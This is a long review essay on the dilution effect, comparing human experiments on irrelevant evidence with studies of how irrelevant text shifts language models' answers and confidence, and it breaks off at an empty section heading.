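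A large shift is reasonable only if listeners have grounds to think that the extra detail counts against the obvious conclusion, as they sometimes do. Hotaling and colleagues give the example of a prosecutor whose first witness is confident that she saw John Smith rob a bank, and whose second witness saw only a man of Smith's height and race. The second statement slightly favors guilt, but people usually think Smith is less likely to be guilty after hearing it. They may be reasoning that a prosecutor with better evidence would have presented it. That reasoning is less convincing when a psychologist describes a student's hobbies, because the psychologist isn't trying to win a case.

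### Kemmelmeier's objections

Warning people that some facts may be irrelevant could remove dilution simply by reminding them to sort the facts. The warning's success therefore doesn't prove that dilution was caused by a belief that the speaker would say only what was relevant. Similarly, people who are told to check their sums make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't mean they had thought checking was unnecessary.

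Kemmelmeier (2007) argues in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* that conversational rules may help people avoid the error without being its source. Kemmelmeier reanalyzed the data from Igou and Bless and found at most weak support for their conversational explanation. A new experiment with 224 people and a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies, provided no support for it. In the experiment, only people with a high personal need for structure, meaning a strong preference for clear and orderly situations, showed dilution.

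If this last result is right and only some personalities are prone to dilution, then dilution is not a general feature of human judgment, and whether an experiment finds it depends partly on who volunteers. But effects that appear in only one part of a sample often fail to replicate, so this one may not replicate either. A 2007 meta-analysis could not include the later null result from Highhouse and colleagues, and pooling published studies exaggerates an effect if researchers who find nothing tend not to publish.

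Igou defended the original study in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) and pointed out limits to an explanation based on people's motives. Kemmelmeier replied in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened* (2007), rejecting the objections but conceding that Igou had raised an open question about how people's motivation to think carefully affects dilution.

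Kemmelmeier also pointed to dilution in accounting audits, where nobody can count on cooperation. Defenders of the conversational explanation could reply that people look for relevance out of habit, even where they shouldn't expect it. That is plausible, but it concedes that dilution in these cases is not reasonable, since a misapplied habit is the kind of bias the first researchers described.

The conversational explanation is harder to apply to experiments without words. In one of the two reported in *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*, 47 people watched a grid of flickering pixels and decided whether blue or orange was more common. White pixels, which were irrelevant to the decision, made up none, a sixth, a third or half of the grid, and they lowered people's confidence. It is hard to see how people could have taken the white pixels as a hint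 about the answer.

The researchers were testing a theory in which people keep three running counts: moments that favor blue, moments that favor orange, and moments that favor neither. If the third count reaches its limit first, the person guesses. The higher the third count, the less confident the person is. This resembles a reset to 50% more than a gradual averaging of evidence. But the white pixels may also have made the colors harder to compare, and someone who finds a task harder has good reason to be less confident.

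### Witnesses in place of the experimenter

Madsen and colleagues tried to remove the experimenter's authority while keeping the wording the same. In their court case, some participants read witnesses' statements about Siem's threats, long strides and bright clothes, while others read the same statements with no source named. Both groups estimated the probability that Siem was guilty before and after reading.

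| Source of the statements | What people read | Estimate before | Estimate after | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None named | Threats only | 60.7% | 69.9% | 0.003 |
| None named | Threats and useless details | 64.4% | 69.2% | 0.072 |
| Witnesses | Threats only | 59.0% | 66.3% | 0.006 |
| Witnesses | Threats and useless details | 62.7% | 61.3% | 0.648 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Madsen and colleagues found a significant rise in both groups that read only about the threats, but not in the two groups that also read useless details. They took this pattern as a sign of dilution.

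But a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in another do not show that the groups differ. When the statements had no named source, the two rises differed by 4.4 points. The published figures imply that this difference has a standard error of about 4 points and a p-value of about 0.27, so chance could easily explain it.

Madsen and colleagues also ran the proper test, which compares the changes directly. For both versions together, it gave a p-value of 0.019 in favor of dilution. Most of that evidence comes from the version with witnesses, where the same calculation gives about 0.03. But in that version, the threats always came from a trustworthy social worker and the useless details from a drug user with a paranoid disorder. The version without this flaw doesn't show dilution by itself.

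A second study, with 100 new participants, swapped which witness gave which testimony for half of them. Participants now predicted how convinced a jury would be, first by the threats alone and then by the threats and the useless details. When the social worker reported the threats, the average estimate rose from 57.4% to 71.6%, then fell to 63.8% after the unreliable witness described Siem's clothes. When the unreliable witness reported the threats, the average fell from 64.2% to 56.1%. The social worker's useless details then raised it to 58.6%, which was not a significant change.

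Madsen and colleagues conclude that dilution is strong when an unreliable person supplies the useless details and absent when a reliable person does. The second half does not follow, because the threats didn't raise the estimate when the unreliable witness reported them, so there was no increase for the useless details to dilute. A fair test would also need a trial in which one reliable witness reported the threats and another reliable witness reported the useless details.

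Participants' comments suggest that the courtroom setting did not remove the assumption of relevance either. One thought the prosecution might lose credibility by calling a witness with nothing substantial to offer. Somebody still chooses what the jury hears in a trial, so jurors can wonder about a prosecutor's motives just as students can wonder about an experimenter's. Of the 30 people who commented after the reliable witness reported the threats, 13 thought adding the unreliable witness would make a difference to the jury, and 11 thought it would not.

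### The human effect to compare with models

The grade task is a poor standard for judging language models. The best attempt to repeat it found no effect, nobody knows the right forecast for Robert, and participants may have taken the trivia about him as a hint. If a model predicted less extreme grades when its prompt mentions tennis, it would match a result that people may not produce reliably.

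Tasks with stated probabilities are a better comparison, and the best of these is the urn task of Albertazzi and colleagues. Participants knew that a white ball was equally likely from either urn and that each draw was random. They had no good reason to take a white ball as a hint, yet some still went back to 50%. Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger told their participants much the same thing in 1996.

This evidence supports a narrower effect than the one in the early literature. Some people, but not most, abandon a well-supported estimate and return to the neutral value of 50% after seeing an item with a likelihood ratio of 1. The evidence for a return to exactly 50% comes mainly from one laboratory, and LaBella and Koehler's result suggests that the size of the effect will vary between groups. A matching test for a language model would state the probabilities, add an item with a likelihood ratio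 of 1, and record each answer separately, because an average could hide the returns to 50%. It would also need the control that Albertazzi and colleagues used, which replaces the useless item with a message that there is nothing new.

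## The case that language models dilute evidence as people do

In several experiments, irrelevant text shifted language models' answers in a consistent direction, usually toward doubt. Noise alone would cause errors in every direction. In the fullest test, by Watanabe and colleagues, a model compares two patient descriptions and picks the one that contains enough information for a decision.

### Medical cases that look undecided

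The decisions follow clinical scoring systems, which give points for facts about a patient and set a threshold for action. CHADS2, for example, estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or ministroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

In one pair, the first patient is 80 years old and has had heart failure but not diabetes. That already makes two points, so the patient is at high risk whatever the missing facts are. The second patient has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes, and the description doesn't mention age or strokes. The total could be anything from 1 to 4, so this description is insufficient. The researchers then add a sentence that doesn't affect the score to one of the descriptions, such as "Family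 history included maternal osteoarthritis."

Their measure, attraction, subtracts one error rate from the other:

attraction = error rate with the text in the insufficient description − error rate with the text in the sufficient description

Picking the insufficient description is always the mistake. A positive attraction therefore means that models tend to pick whichever description has the added text, and a negative one means that they tend to avoid it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without written reasoning, the useless sentence gives 0.267 − 0.475, or about −0.21. The other four models also avoided the description with the useless sentence:

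| Model, without reasoning | Error rate, useless sentence in the sufficient description | Error rate, useless sentence in the insufficient description | Attraction, useless sentence | Attraction, relevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5% | 26.7% | −0.21 | +0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.8% | 39.2% | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.2% | 18.3% | −0.36 | +0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.7% | 27.5% | −0.34 | +0.08 |
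| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.0% | 30.8% | −0.19 | +0.14 |

The last column shows what happened when the researchers added a relevant fact of about the same length. In the example, they might add that the second patient is 68. The total would then be either 1 or 3, so the description would still be insufficient, but models became more likely to pick it. The irrelevant addition had the opposite effect, so length alone cannot explain the results.

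Averaging could explain both effects. Suppose a model rates each description by the average value of its statements, counting a relevant fact as 1 and anything else as 0. A description with three relevant facts and one other statement scores 0.75. Adding another relevant fact raises the score to 0.80, and adding a useless sentence instead lowers it to 0.60. But when the models reasoned first, the effect of the useless sentence nearly disappeared in most of them, while the effect of the relevant fact remained in all but GPT-5.5. Watanabe and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate biases.

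The results fit dilution only if the models were judging the patient's risk. The patient may be at high risk, at low risk or impossible to classify. "Impossible to classify" is the neutral answer, and the useless sentence moved models toward it, as dilution would. If the models were instead judging whether the description was sufficient, the neutral value would be 50%, and dilution would make a sufficient description look less sufficient and an insufficient one look more sufficient. Errors would then rise whichever description the sentence was added to, but they fell in all five models when it was added to the insufficient one.

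In some models, each addition of useless text had less effect than the one before, as averaging predicts. For Qwen3.5-27B, attraction went from −0.36 with one useless sentence to −0.62 when the useless text doubled the length of the description, and −0.68 when it quadrupled the length. For GPT-5.5 the figures were −0.21, −0.28 and −0.23, so nearly all of the effect came from the first sentence. For Claude Opus 4.5 they were −0.17, −0.19 and −0.34, so the last addition had more effect than the second.

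The experiment may overstate how strongly models react to useless text. Without any added text, they misjudged 34% to 43% of pairs, when guessing would get 50% wrong, and a model that is already unsure is probably easier to sway. Watanabe and colleagues also had the models compare pairs partly because side-by-side comparison amplifies superficial cues. They have not tested whether models show the same bias when they judge one description alone. They wrote only one short useless sentence for each of the 15 scoring systems, although Peters and Rothbart's experiments on people show how much the result can depend on the choice of details.

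### A shift toward "no"

*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Each model saw an image and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image contained a particular object. The researchers added an unrelated Wikipedia sentence after the question. They discarded any sentences related to the image and removed words such as "yes" and "no."

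In 15 of the 16 combinations of four models and four sets of questions, the model said yes less often when the prompt included the unrelated sentence. Introducing the sentence as a caption that was "possibly related to the image" often made the shift larger. The biggest change was in Qwen2-VL-7B, on a set where half of the correct answers were yes. It said yes 53% of the time without the sentence, 50% with it, and 11% when the prompt called it possibly related.

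This resembles the conversational explanation of dilution in people. Warning people that some details may be irrelevant can weaken dilution, and telling a model that a sentence may be relevant seems to strengthen it. Models also react to the way a prompt presents real evidence. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models the same new fact either as something they had learned or as something that "someone said." The second wording reduced the fact's effect on their probability estimates in 13 of 15 model setups.

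But the evidence for a conversational effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment is uneven. The words "possibly related" made little difference to one of the four models, InternVL3. In another, LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the effect occurred without any irrelevant text. On one set of questions, the introduction alone changed 13.5% of the model's answers, compared with 16.5% when the unrelated sentence followed, though an introduction that promises a caption and gives none is odd in itself. A neutral introduction changed 6.7% of answers alone and 14.5% with the sentence, so the sentence had some effect of its own.

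With the unrelated sentence introduced as possibly related, LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of positive answers fell from 47% to 27% when the options were "yes" and "no," but rose from 44% to 87% when they were "true" and "false." The rise is evidence against one reasonable explanation for the shift toward "no." A caption that does not mention a dog is weak evidence that the image contains no dog, so a model that took the sentence for a real caption would be right to lower its probability of a dog. But that model should also have answered "false" more often.

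Irrelevant text made this model favor one word in each pair, and the favored word happened to be negative in one pair and positive in the other. So at least in this model, the text did not produce a general doubt about what was in the image.

### Weaker confidence in both answers

Wang and colleagues also found a change that looks more like dilution. They measured how strongly a model favored one answer with a margin, which is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no." A margin of 0 means an even split. The margin with irrelevant text was close to a straight-line function of the margin without it:

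new margin = a × old margin + b

If a is below 1, the model's preferences weaken, whichever answer it preferred. If b is below 0, they also shift toward "no." On one set of questions, with the sentence introduced as possibly related, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. With these values, the formula lowers a 95% probability of "yes" to about 64%. It lowers 73% to about 38%, which changes the answer, and raises 5% only to about 6%.

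The formula has the same form as the averaging model that Lopes describes, except that it averages margins. The old evidence keeps a weight of 0.55, the added text gets the remaining 0.45, and −1.05 is 0.45 times a value of about −2.3. The added text therefore has the same effect as evidence that puts the probability of "yes" at 9%. If the text were neutral, its value would be 0, and the average would move toward an even split.

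That is nearly what happened when the sentence came before the question instead of after it: a was 0.73 and b was −0.04. With these values, a 95% probability of "yes" falls to about 89%, and a 5% probability rises to about 10%. The model lost about as much confidence in "yes" as in "no", but its accuracy stayed at about 86% and fewer than 4% of its answers changed.

This is the closest match to human dilution in these experiments, because the movement is symmetrical and goes toward a real neutral value. It still needs a better control, because Wang and colleagues tested the introduction alone only when it came after the question, so the introduction could have caused some of the loss of confidence. Longer passages also did not weaken the margins more (the slope a was 0.70 for short passages and 0.74 for long ones), although the simplest form of averaging would give more weight to more text.

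Wang and colleagues also ran a test similar to Lopes's test with weak supporting evidence. They added a true statement to the prompt, again introduced as possibly related. When the object in question was present and the statement said so, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average margin fell from 2.10 to 1.16. The fall resembles the error Lopes found in people, but the introduction probably caused it. The true statement probably raised the model's confidence, because the formula the researchers fitted for the introduction alone predicts a larger fall, to about 0.31.

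The effect was regular enough for Wang and colleagues to reverse much of it. They estimated a and b on some questions and used them to correct the margins on others. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correction cut the share of answers that differed from the originals from 16.6% to 6.1% on one set of questions. The model must therefore have kept its judgment of the image in a weaker form. People who reset their estimates to 50% after a useless clue seem to discard their old judgment, so this model behaved more like someone who averages.

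All four models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the detailed results come from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which dates from 2023. The formula also fits some models poorly. For Qwen2-VL-7B, which had the largest shift toward "no," it explained only 42% of the variation in margins on the set of questions where that shift occurred.

### What models say about their confidence

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether language models meet a basic requirement of Bayes' rule, that irrelevant evidence should leave confidence unchanged. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science, trivia and math questions and had the models state their confidence. To produce irrelevant evidence, they paired each question with the supporting text for another question in the same set.

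| Model and questions | Confidence, no evidence | Confidence, irrelevant evidence | Accuracy, no evidence | Accuracy, irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 85.1% | 71.4% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5, math | 74.0% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o, science | 92.5% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 91.5% | 87.8% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
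| GPT-4o, math | 92.4% | 89.0% | 24.0% | 19.5% |

Confidence fell in five of the six comparisons, so the models broke the rule in the direction that dilution predicts. But accuracy fell too. On science questions, GPT-3.5 became 14 percentage points less confident and 14 points less accurate. A model that makes more mistakes should be less confident, so this drop doesn't show excessive caution. GPT-4o's results on trivia are more like dilution, because its confidence fell by nearly 4 points while its accuracy hardly changed.

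The irrelevant text here was the only evidence in the prompt, unlike the useless details in the human experiments, so whatever it diluted must have been knowledge the model gained in training. When Kim and colleagues added false sentences to good evidence, confidence on science and trivia questions stayed within 1 percentage point of its level with the good evidence alone. If the model averaged the evidence, its confidence should have clearly fallen, because the false sentences contradicted the good evidence.

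Confidence and accuracy stayed closer to their levels without any evidence when the irrelevant text came from a completely different field, such as a math solution next to a science question. Fein and Hilton likewise found that, in people, plainly irrelevant details did little to dilute a stereotype. Text on a similar subject may be harder for a model to ignore because it could plausibly contain the answer.

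### Useless additions during a diagnosis

Doctors and their software usually receive evidence a piece at a time. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) presented models with 1,050 cases from medical journals in the same way. After each new finding, the model either waited for more or committed to one of ten diagnoses. The researchers stopped each case at several points and continued it in two versions, one that repeated a finding the model had already seen and one that added a remark such as "The weather is sunny today."

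Neither addition tells the model anything new about the patient, so its next response should be the same in both versions. Across nine models, the responses differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. In those cases, the model either chose different diagnoses or committed to a diagnosis in one version and waited in the other.

This shows that text without new information can change a medical decision, but not that it dilutes evidence. Feng and colleagues do not report whether the remark about the weather made models more hesitant. The difference might arise because a model counts the repeated finding twice and becomes too sure. A comparison with a version that adds nothing would help separate these explanations, as the control with no new information did in Albertazzi and colleagues' experiment.

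Some of the differences may also reflect general instability. When Feng and colleagues changed only the letters that labeled the ten diagnoses, the final outcome changed in 9.7% to 28.8% of cases. A model whose answer can change with the labels will probably also react to a remark about the weather, without weighing it as evidence.

### Models that avoid extreme scores anyway

A model might give moderate answers whether or not its prompt contains anything irrelevant. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, asked models to score drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, in which patients draw a clock that shows ten past eleven. The scale runs from 0, for a drawing unrecognizable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The prompt contained only the drawing and the scoring rules.

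The models still gave too few extreme scores. Of 97 drawings that deserved a 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a 1. Of 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Adding thirty scored examples to the prompt raised the share of correct scores from 22% to 52% for drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% for those that deserved a 0.

Some of this is unavoidable, because a mistake about a drawing that deserves a 0 or a 5 can only go toward the middle. Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 avoided the top score even though it could use it, since it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4. But it gave a 5 to those drawings slightly more often than to drawings that deserved a 5, so it may have been unable to tell the two groups apart.

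Moderate scores are evidence of dilution only if adding irrelevant text makes them more moderate. Watanabe and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both compared scores with and without irrelevant text, so a constant preference for the middle cannot explain their results. Someone who looked only at a model's final scores could mistake that preference for dilution.

None of the studies described here uses the design of the best-known human experiment, from 1981, in which people predicted a student's grades with and without useless details. A repeat with a language model would be harder to interpret if the model already predicted a grade close to the average from study hours alone, because the details could then move its prediction only slightly closer to the average. The model might also recognize the task from descriptions of dilution in its training data, and either give the answer the researchers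 are looking for or avoid it. New materials would make the task harder to recognize.

Models asked for a single probability tend to choose values near 0 or 100%, according to earlier research that Jhang describes, so a general preference for the middle can't explain every moderate answer. But an estimate of 100% can only stay the same or fall, so even random changes would look like dilution. Jhang reduced the number of extreme answers by asking for five estimates, each with a weight, and averaging them, but the averages also usually moved less in response to real evidence.

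### Larger models and Bayes' rule

If larger models handle evidence better, dilution might disappear with scale. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models revise their beliefs. In one example, a speaker's favorite author might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the speaker then mentions preferring social observers.

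The researchers calculated the probability the model gave that remark if the favorite was Austen, and the probability if it was Shakespeare. The ratio of these probabilities is the model's own likelihood ratio, and under Bayes' rule the odds between the two writers should change by that factor. The researchers then measured how much the odds changed and calculated the correlation between the logarithms of the expected and actual changes. A model that followed Bayes' rule perfectly would have a correlation of 1.

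Larger models generally came closer. In the Llama 3 family, the correlation was 0.66 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.67 at 3 billion parameters to 0.74 at 15 billion. This is some reason to doubt that language models will keep diluting evidence.

However, the correlation can be high even when the changes are consistently too small. The slope relating actual to expected changes was below 1 for every model. It was 0.48 for the larger Qwen model, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 9 would typically multiply them by only about 2.9. Shanteau's participants showed the same conservatism with beads. Noise in the expected changes would also lower the slope, so the models may have been less conservative than it suggests.

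Conservatism, which is reacting too weakly to good evidence, is a different error from dilution, in which a model also reacts to evidence that should have no effect. Imran and colleagues did not test irrelevant evidence, so their results do not show whether larger models dilute less. They also tested only base models, of up to about 15 billion parameters. In Watanabe and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which have had further training, still reacted to useless sentences when they answered without reasoning.

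## The case that language models fail in a different way

In many experiments with irrelevant text, models have given definite wrong answers, missed facts in the prompt, or switched between right and wrong answers in no consistent direction, rather than moving toward a neutral value. If these failures are typical, a model given irrelevant text is not much like a person who has become too cautious about good evidence.

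In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is now 24. The added sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. Each problem had many versions with different added sentences. Models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family solved every version of at most 18% of the problems they could solve without the added sentence.

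That figure exaggerates the problem, because a single failure disqualifies a problem. A model with a 96% chance of solving each of 40 versions would solve all 40 only about 20% of the time. Telling the models they could ignore irrelevant information improved their results. With the best method, at least one of 20 attempts at a problem was right 99.7% of the time, so the models were still able to solve it.

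The models' mistakes were wrong numbers, such as a wrong age for Jessica, rather than more cautious estimates. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, controlled the irrelevant material more precisely and found that it affected both the steps that models chose and their arithmetic.

### Facts in the middle of a long input

Another early study, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), found that models often missed facts in the middle of long inputs. The models received a question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They did best when that passage came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the middle, it could do worse than with none.

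Simple averaging does not explain this result. Averaging should have weakened the useful passage equally wherever it was, but the useless passages did much less harm when the useful one came first or last. The useless passages were also the search results that best matched the question, so some of the harm may have come from wrong answers they suggested.

This problem has largely disappeared in newer models when they only need to look up a fact. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the useful document among five positions in a set of 20. In English, this changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, or about 10 questions out of 500. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy changed by more than 20 points in 2023, although on a different set of questions. Small models are still more sensitive to position, with a change of 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

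Language models still solve problems less reliably in the middle of a long input than at the end. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) surrounded arithmetic problems with other problems and their worked solutions. With about 64,000 tokens of this material, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems when they came at the end and 8% when they came in the middle.

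Three of four newer models did about equally well in both places, within 6 points. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points. (Each figure comes from only 50 problems.)

When the five older models got problems in the middle wrong, they often seem to have answered the wrong question. Of their mistakes on these problems, 76% matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% of their mistakes on problems at the end. Some matches must be coincidences, because the answers are often small whole numbers, but coincidence would affect both positions. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues put a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token input, all nine models did about as well as when the problem appeared only at the end.

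### Length without content

Long inputs usually contain more distracting material, so it is hard to tell whether length or content causes a model's errors. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the two. They put all the facts a model needed at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and filler in between. They also asked the model to copy out the facts word for word, to check whether it could still find them.

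Llama-3.1-8B copied the facts perfectly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions when filler brought the prompt to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the questions still fell by 24.2%.

That filler consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they masked the filler, which means that they blocked the model from using it in its calculations. The model then had exactly the same usable text as in a short prompt, only with a longer distance between the facts and the question. Accuracy fell even so:

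| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Llama-3.1-8B, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | Mistral-7B, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School math | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

This is purely an effect of context length. Averaging cannot explain it, because masked filler receives no weight. The distance between the facts and the question does not fully explain it either. When Du and colleagues put the blank spaces first and kept the facts next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

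In one of their examples, a model appears to retreat to a neutral answer, but it contradicts itself in a way that a merely cautious reasoner would not. The problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1, and that x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 blank spaces in the prompt, the model wrote that x2 was 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not determine x3 without more information.

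The facts also remained usable. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant facts from a prompt with about 26,000 tokens of essays, then solve the math problem in a new prompt with only those facts. Its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Llama and Mistral are small, older models, and larger ones lost less accuracy when the filler was blank space. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7 points on school math and not at all on adding numbers, while Gemini 2.0 improved by about 6 points on the math. Length alone therefore does not always reduce accuracy, and the large drops in the table may not apply to current models.

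### The same filler in blocks and in pieces

The arrangement of irrelevant text could also affect how much harm it does. The irrelevant sentences in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* described beautiful scenery, which nobody could mistake for the facts of a case. In one version, the researchers placed these sentences in blocks around a law exam question and removed all line breaks, so that only the meaning of the sentences showed where the question began. In another, they put two filler sentences between every two sentences of the question, and between the answer options.

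Accuracy generally fell in both versions. The three small OpenAI models also changed rank, and the same prompt change sometimes helped one model and hurt another. A general pull toward caution would not look like this. But with only 100 questions, a few changed answers can reorder models with similar scores, and the researchers present the experiment as a starting point for discussion.

The two versions also don't isolate the effect of arrangement. The block version added a fixed 20 or 60 sentences, while the amount of filler in the other version depended on the length of the question. A better comparison would use the same sentences in both and change only where they go.

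### Passages that resemble an answer

Content matters most when the irrelevant text looks like an answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a model a question and one passage that did not contain the answer. They told it to answer from the passage, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain an answer. Their measure is:

distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model replies "NO-RESPONSE"

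Passages that scored above 0.8 counted as hard, and those that scored below 0.2 counted as weak. Adding a hard passage to one that contained the answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points across seven models, while adding a weak one lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, was 81.1% accurate with the right passage alone, 80.1% with a weak passage added, and 75.2% with a hard one added.

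In one example, the question is which movie features the song "On the Road Again." The right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. A hard passage says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, the small model Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. With a weak passage about other Willie Nelson songs instead of the hard one, it answered correctly.

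This is nearly the opposite of dilution, which would make the model less sure of *Honeysuckle Rose* without making it surer of anything else. The neutral response in this task is to decline to answer, and a highly distracting passage by definition makes the model less likely to decline.

Amiraz and colleagues chose the hard passages for this property, so the experiment does not show how common they are in practice, though they probably are common. Among the irrelevant passages a search system returned, the highest-ranked were on average the most distracting, and adding a step to improve the ranking made the top ones even more distracting. A better search system may therefore return fewer useless passages but more harmful ones.

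### Gains and losses that cancel

The experiments described so far mostly test for falls in average accuracy. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found in *The Illusion of Robustness* that irrelevant text can change many answers while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged.

To make the text as meaningless as they could, the researchers used a program to generate 10,000 strings of three to eight random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", and discard any that were too common in English. They combined these strings into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each and placed them before questions from four collections. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GPQA has multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions, and SimpleQA asks for short facts.

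Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each context. The change for a question is the share of right answers with the added text minus the share without it. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang summarize these changes in two ways:

instability = average size of the change over all questions, ignoring whether it is up or down

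worst-tail degradation = average fall in the share of right answers over the 10% of questions that suffered most

The first formula is (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N, where Δᵢ is the change on question i and N is the number of questions. For the second, the researchers sort the changes from lowest to highest, average the lowest tenth and reverse the sign.

Suppose a test has ten questions:

| Question | Right answers without the added text | Right answers with it | Change |
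|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | −50 points |
| 2 | 30% | 80% | +50 points |
| 3 to 10 | 80% each | 80% each | 0 |

Average accuracy is 76% in both conditions, so the average shows no effect. Instability is (50 + 50) / 10, or 10 points. Question 1 alone makes up the worst 10% of the questions, so worst-tail degradation is 50 points. The model is much less reliable for a user who asks question 1, and the improvement on question 2 doesn't help that user.

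Chance alone would make both measures positive. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even if nothing has changed. To estimate this noise, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang drew fake "with text" results at random from each model's answers without the text. They did this 1,000 times, calculated both measures each time, and subtracted the averages from the real results. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the subtraction reduced instability from 6.7 to 4.6 points and worst-tail degradation from 36.8 to 26.2 points.

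The corrected results varied widely between models. This table shows the largest value for each model on any of the four collections:

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
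| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

Mistral Large 3's worst-tail degradation of 53.2 points comes from GPQA, where the worst 10% is only 19 questions. The researchers picked those questions because the model did badly on them, which tends to exaggerate the harm. To check for this, they chose the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the fall on the other half. The fall was 61.7 points, so it was not just an effect of the selection.

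The highest instability, 13.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, came mostly from gains, not from gains and losses that cancelled out. About three-quarters of the total movement was upward, and the model's average accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Meaningless letters made this model better at graduate-level science questions, and nobody has explained why.

These figures come from models that are older than the best now available and that answered with no written reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed. GPT-5.5 was the most stable overall of the models that used no reasoning, which is some reason to expect smaller effects in its successors.

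In two of the researchers' examples, random letters changed GPT-5.4's answer, once from right to wrong and once from wrong to right, without making either answer more moderate. Asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 without the letters, it first wrote 19, then corrected itself and chose 20. With the letters, it stayed with 19. The other question asked for the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss on a saw that costs $13 to make, plus $10 in overhead. GPT-5.4 wrongly answered $23 without the letters and correctly answered $13 with them.

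### Different models, different questions

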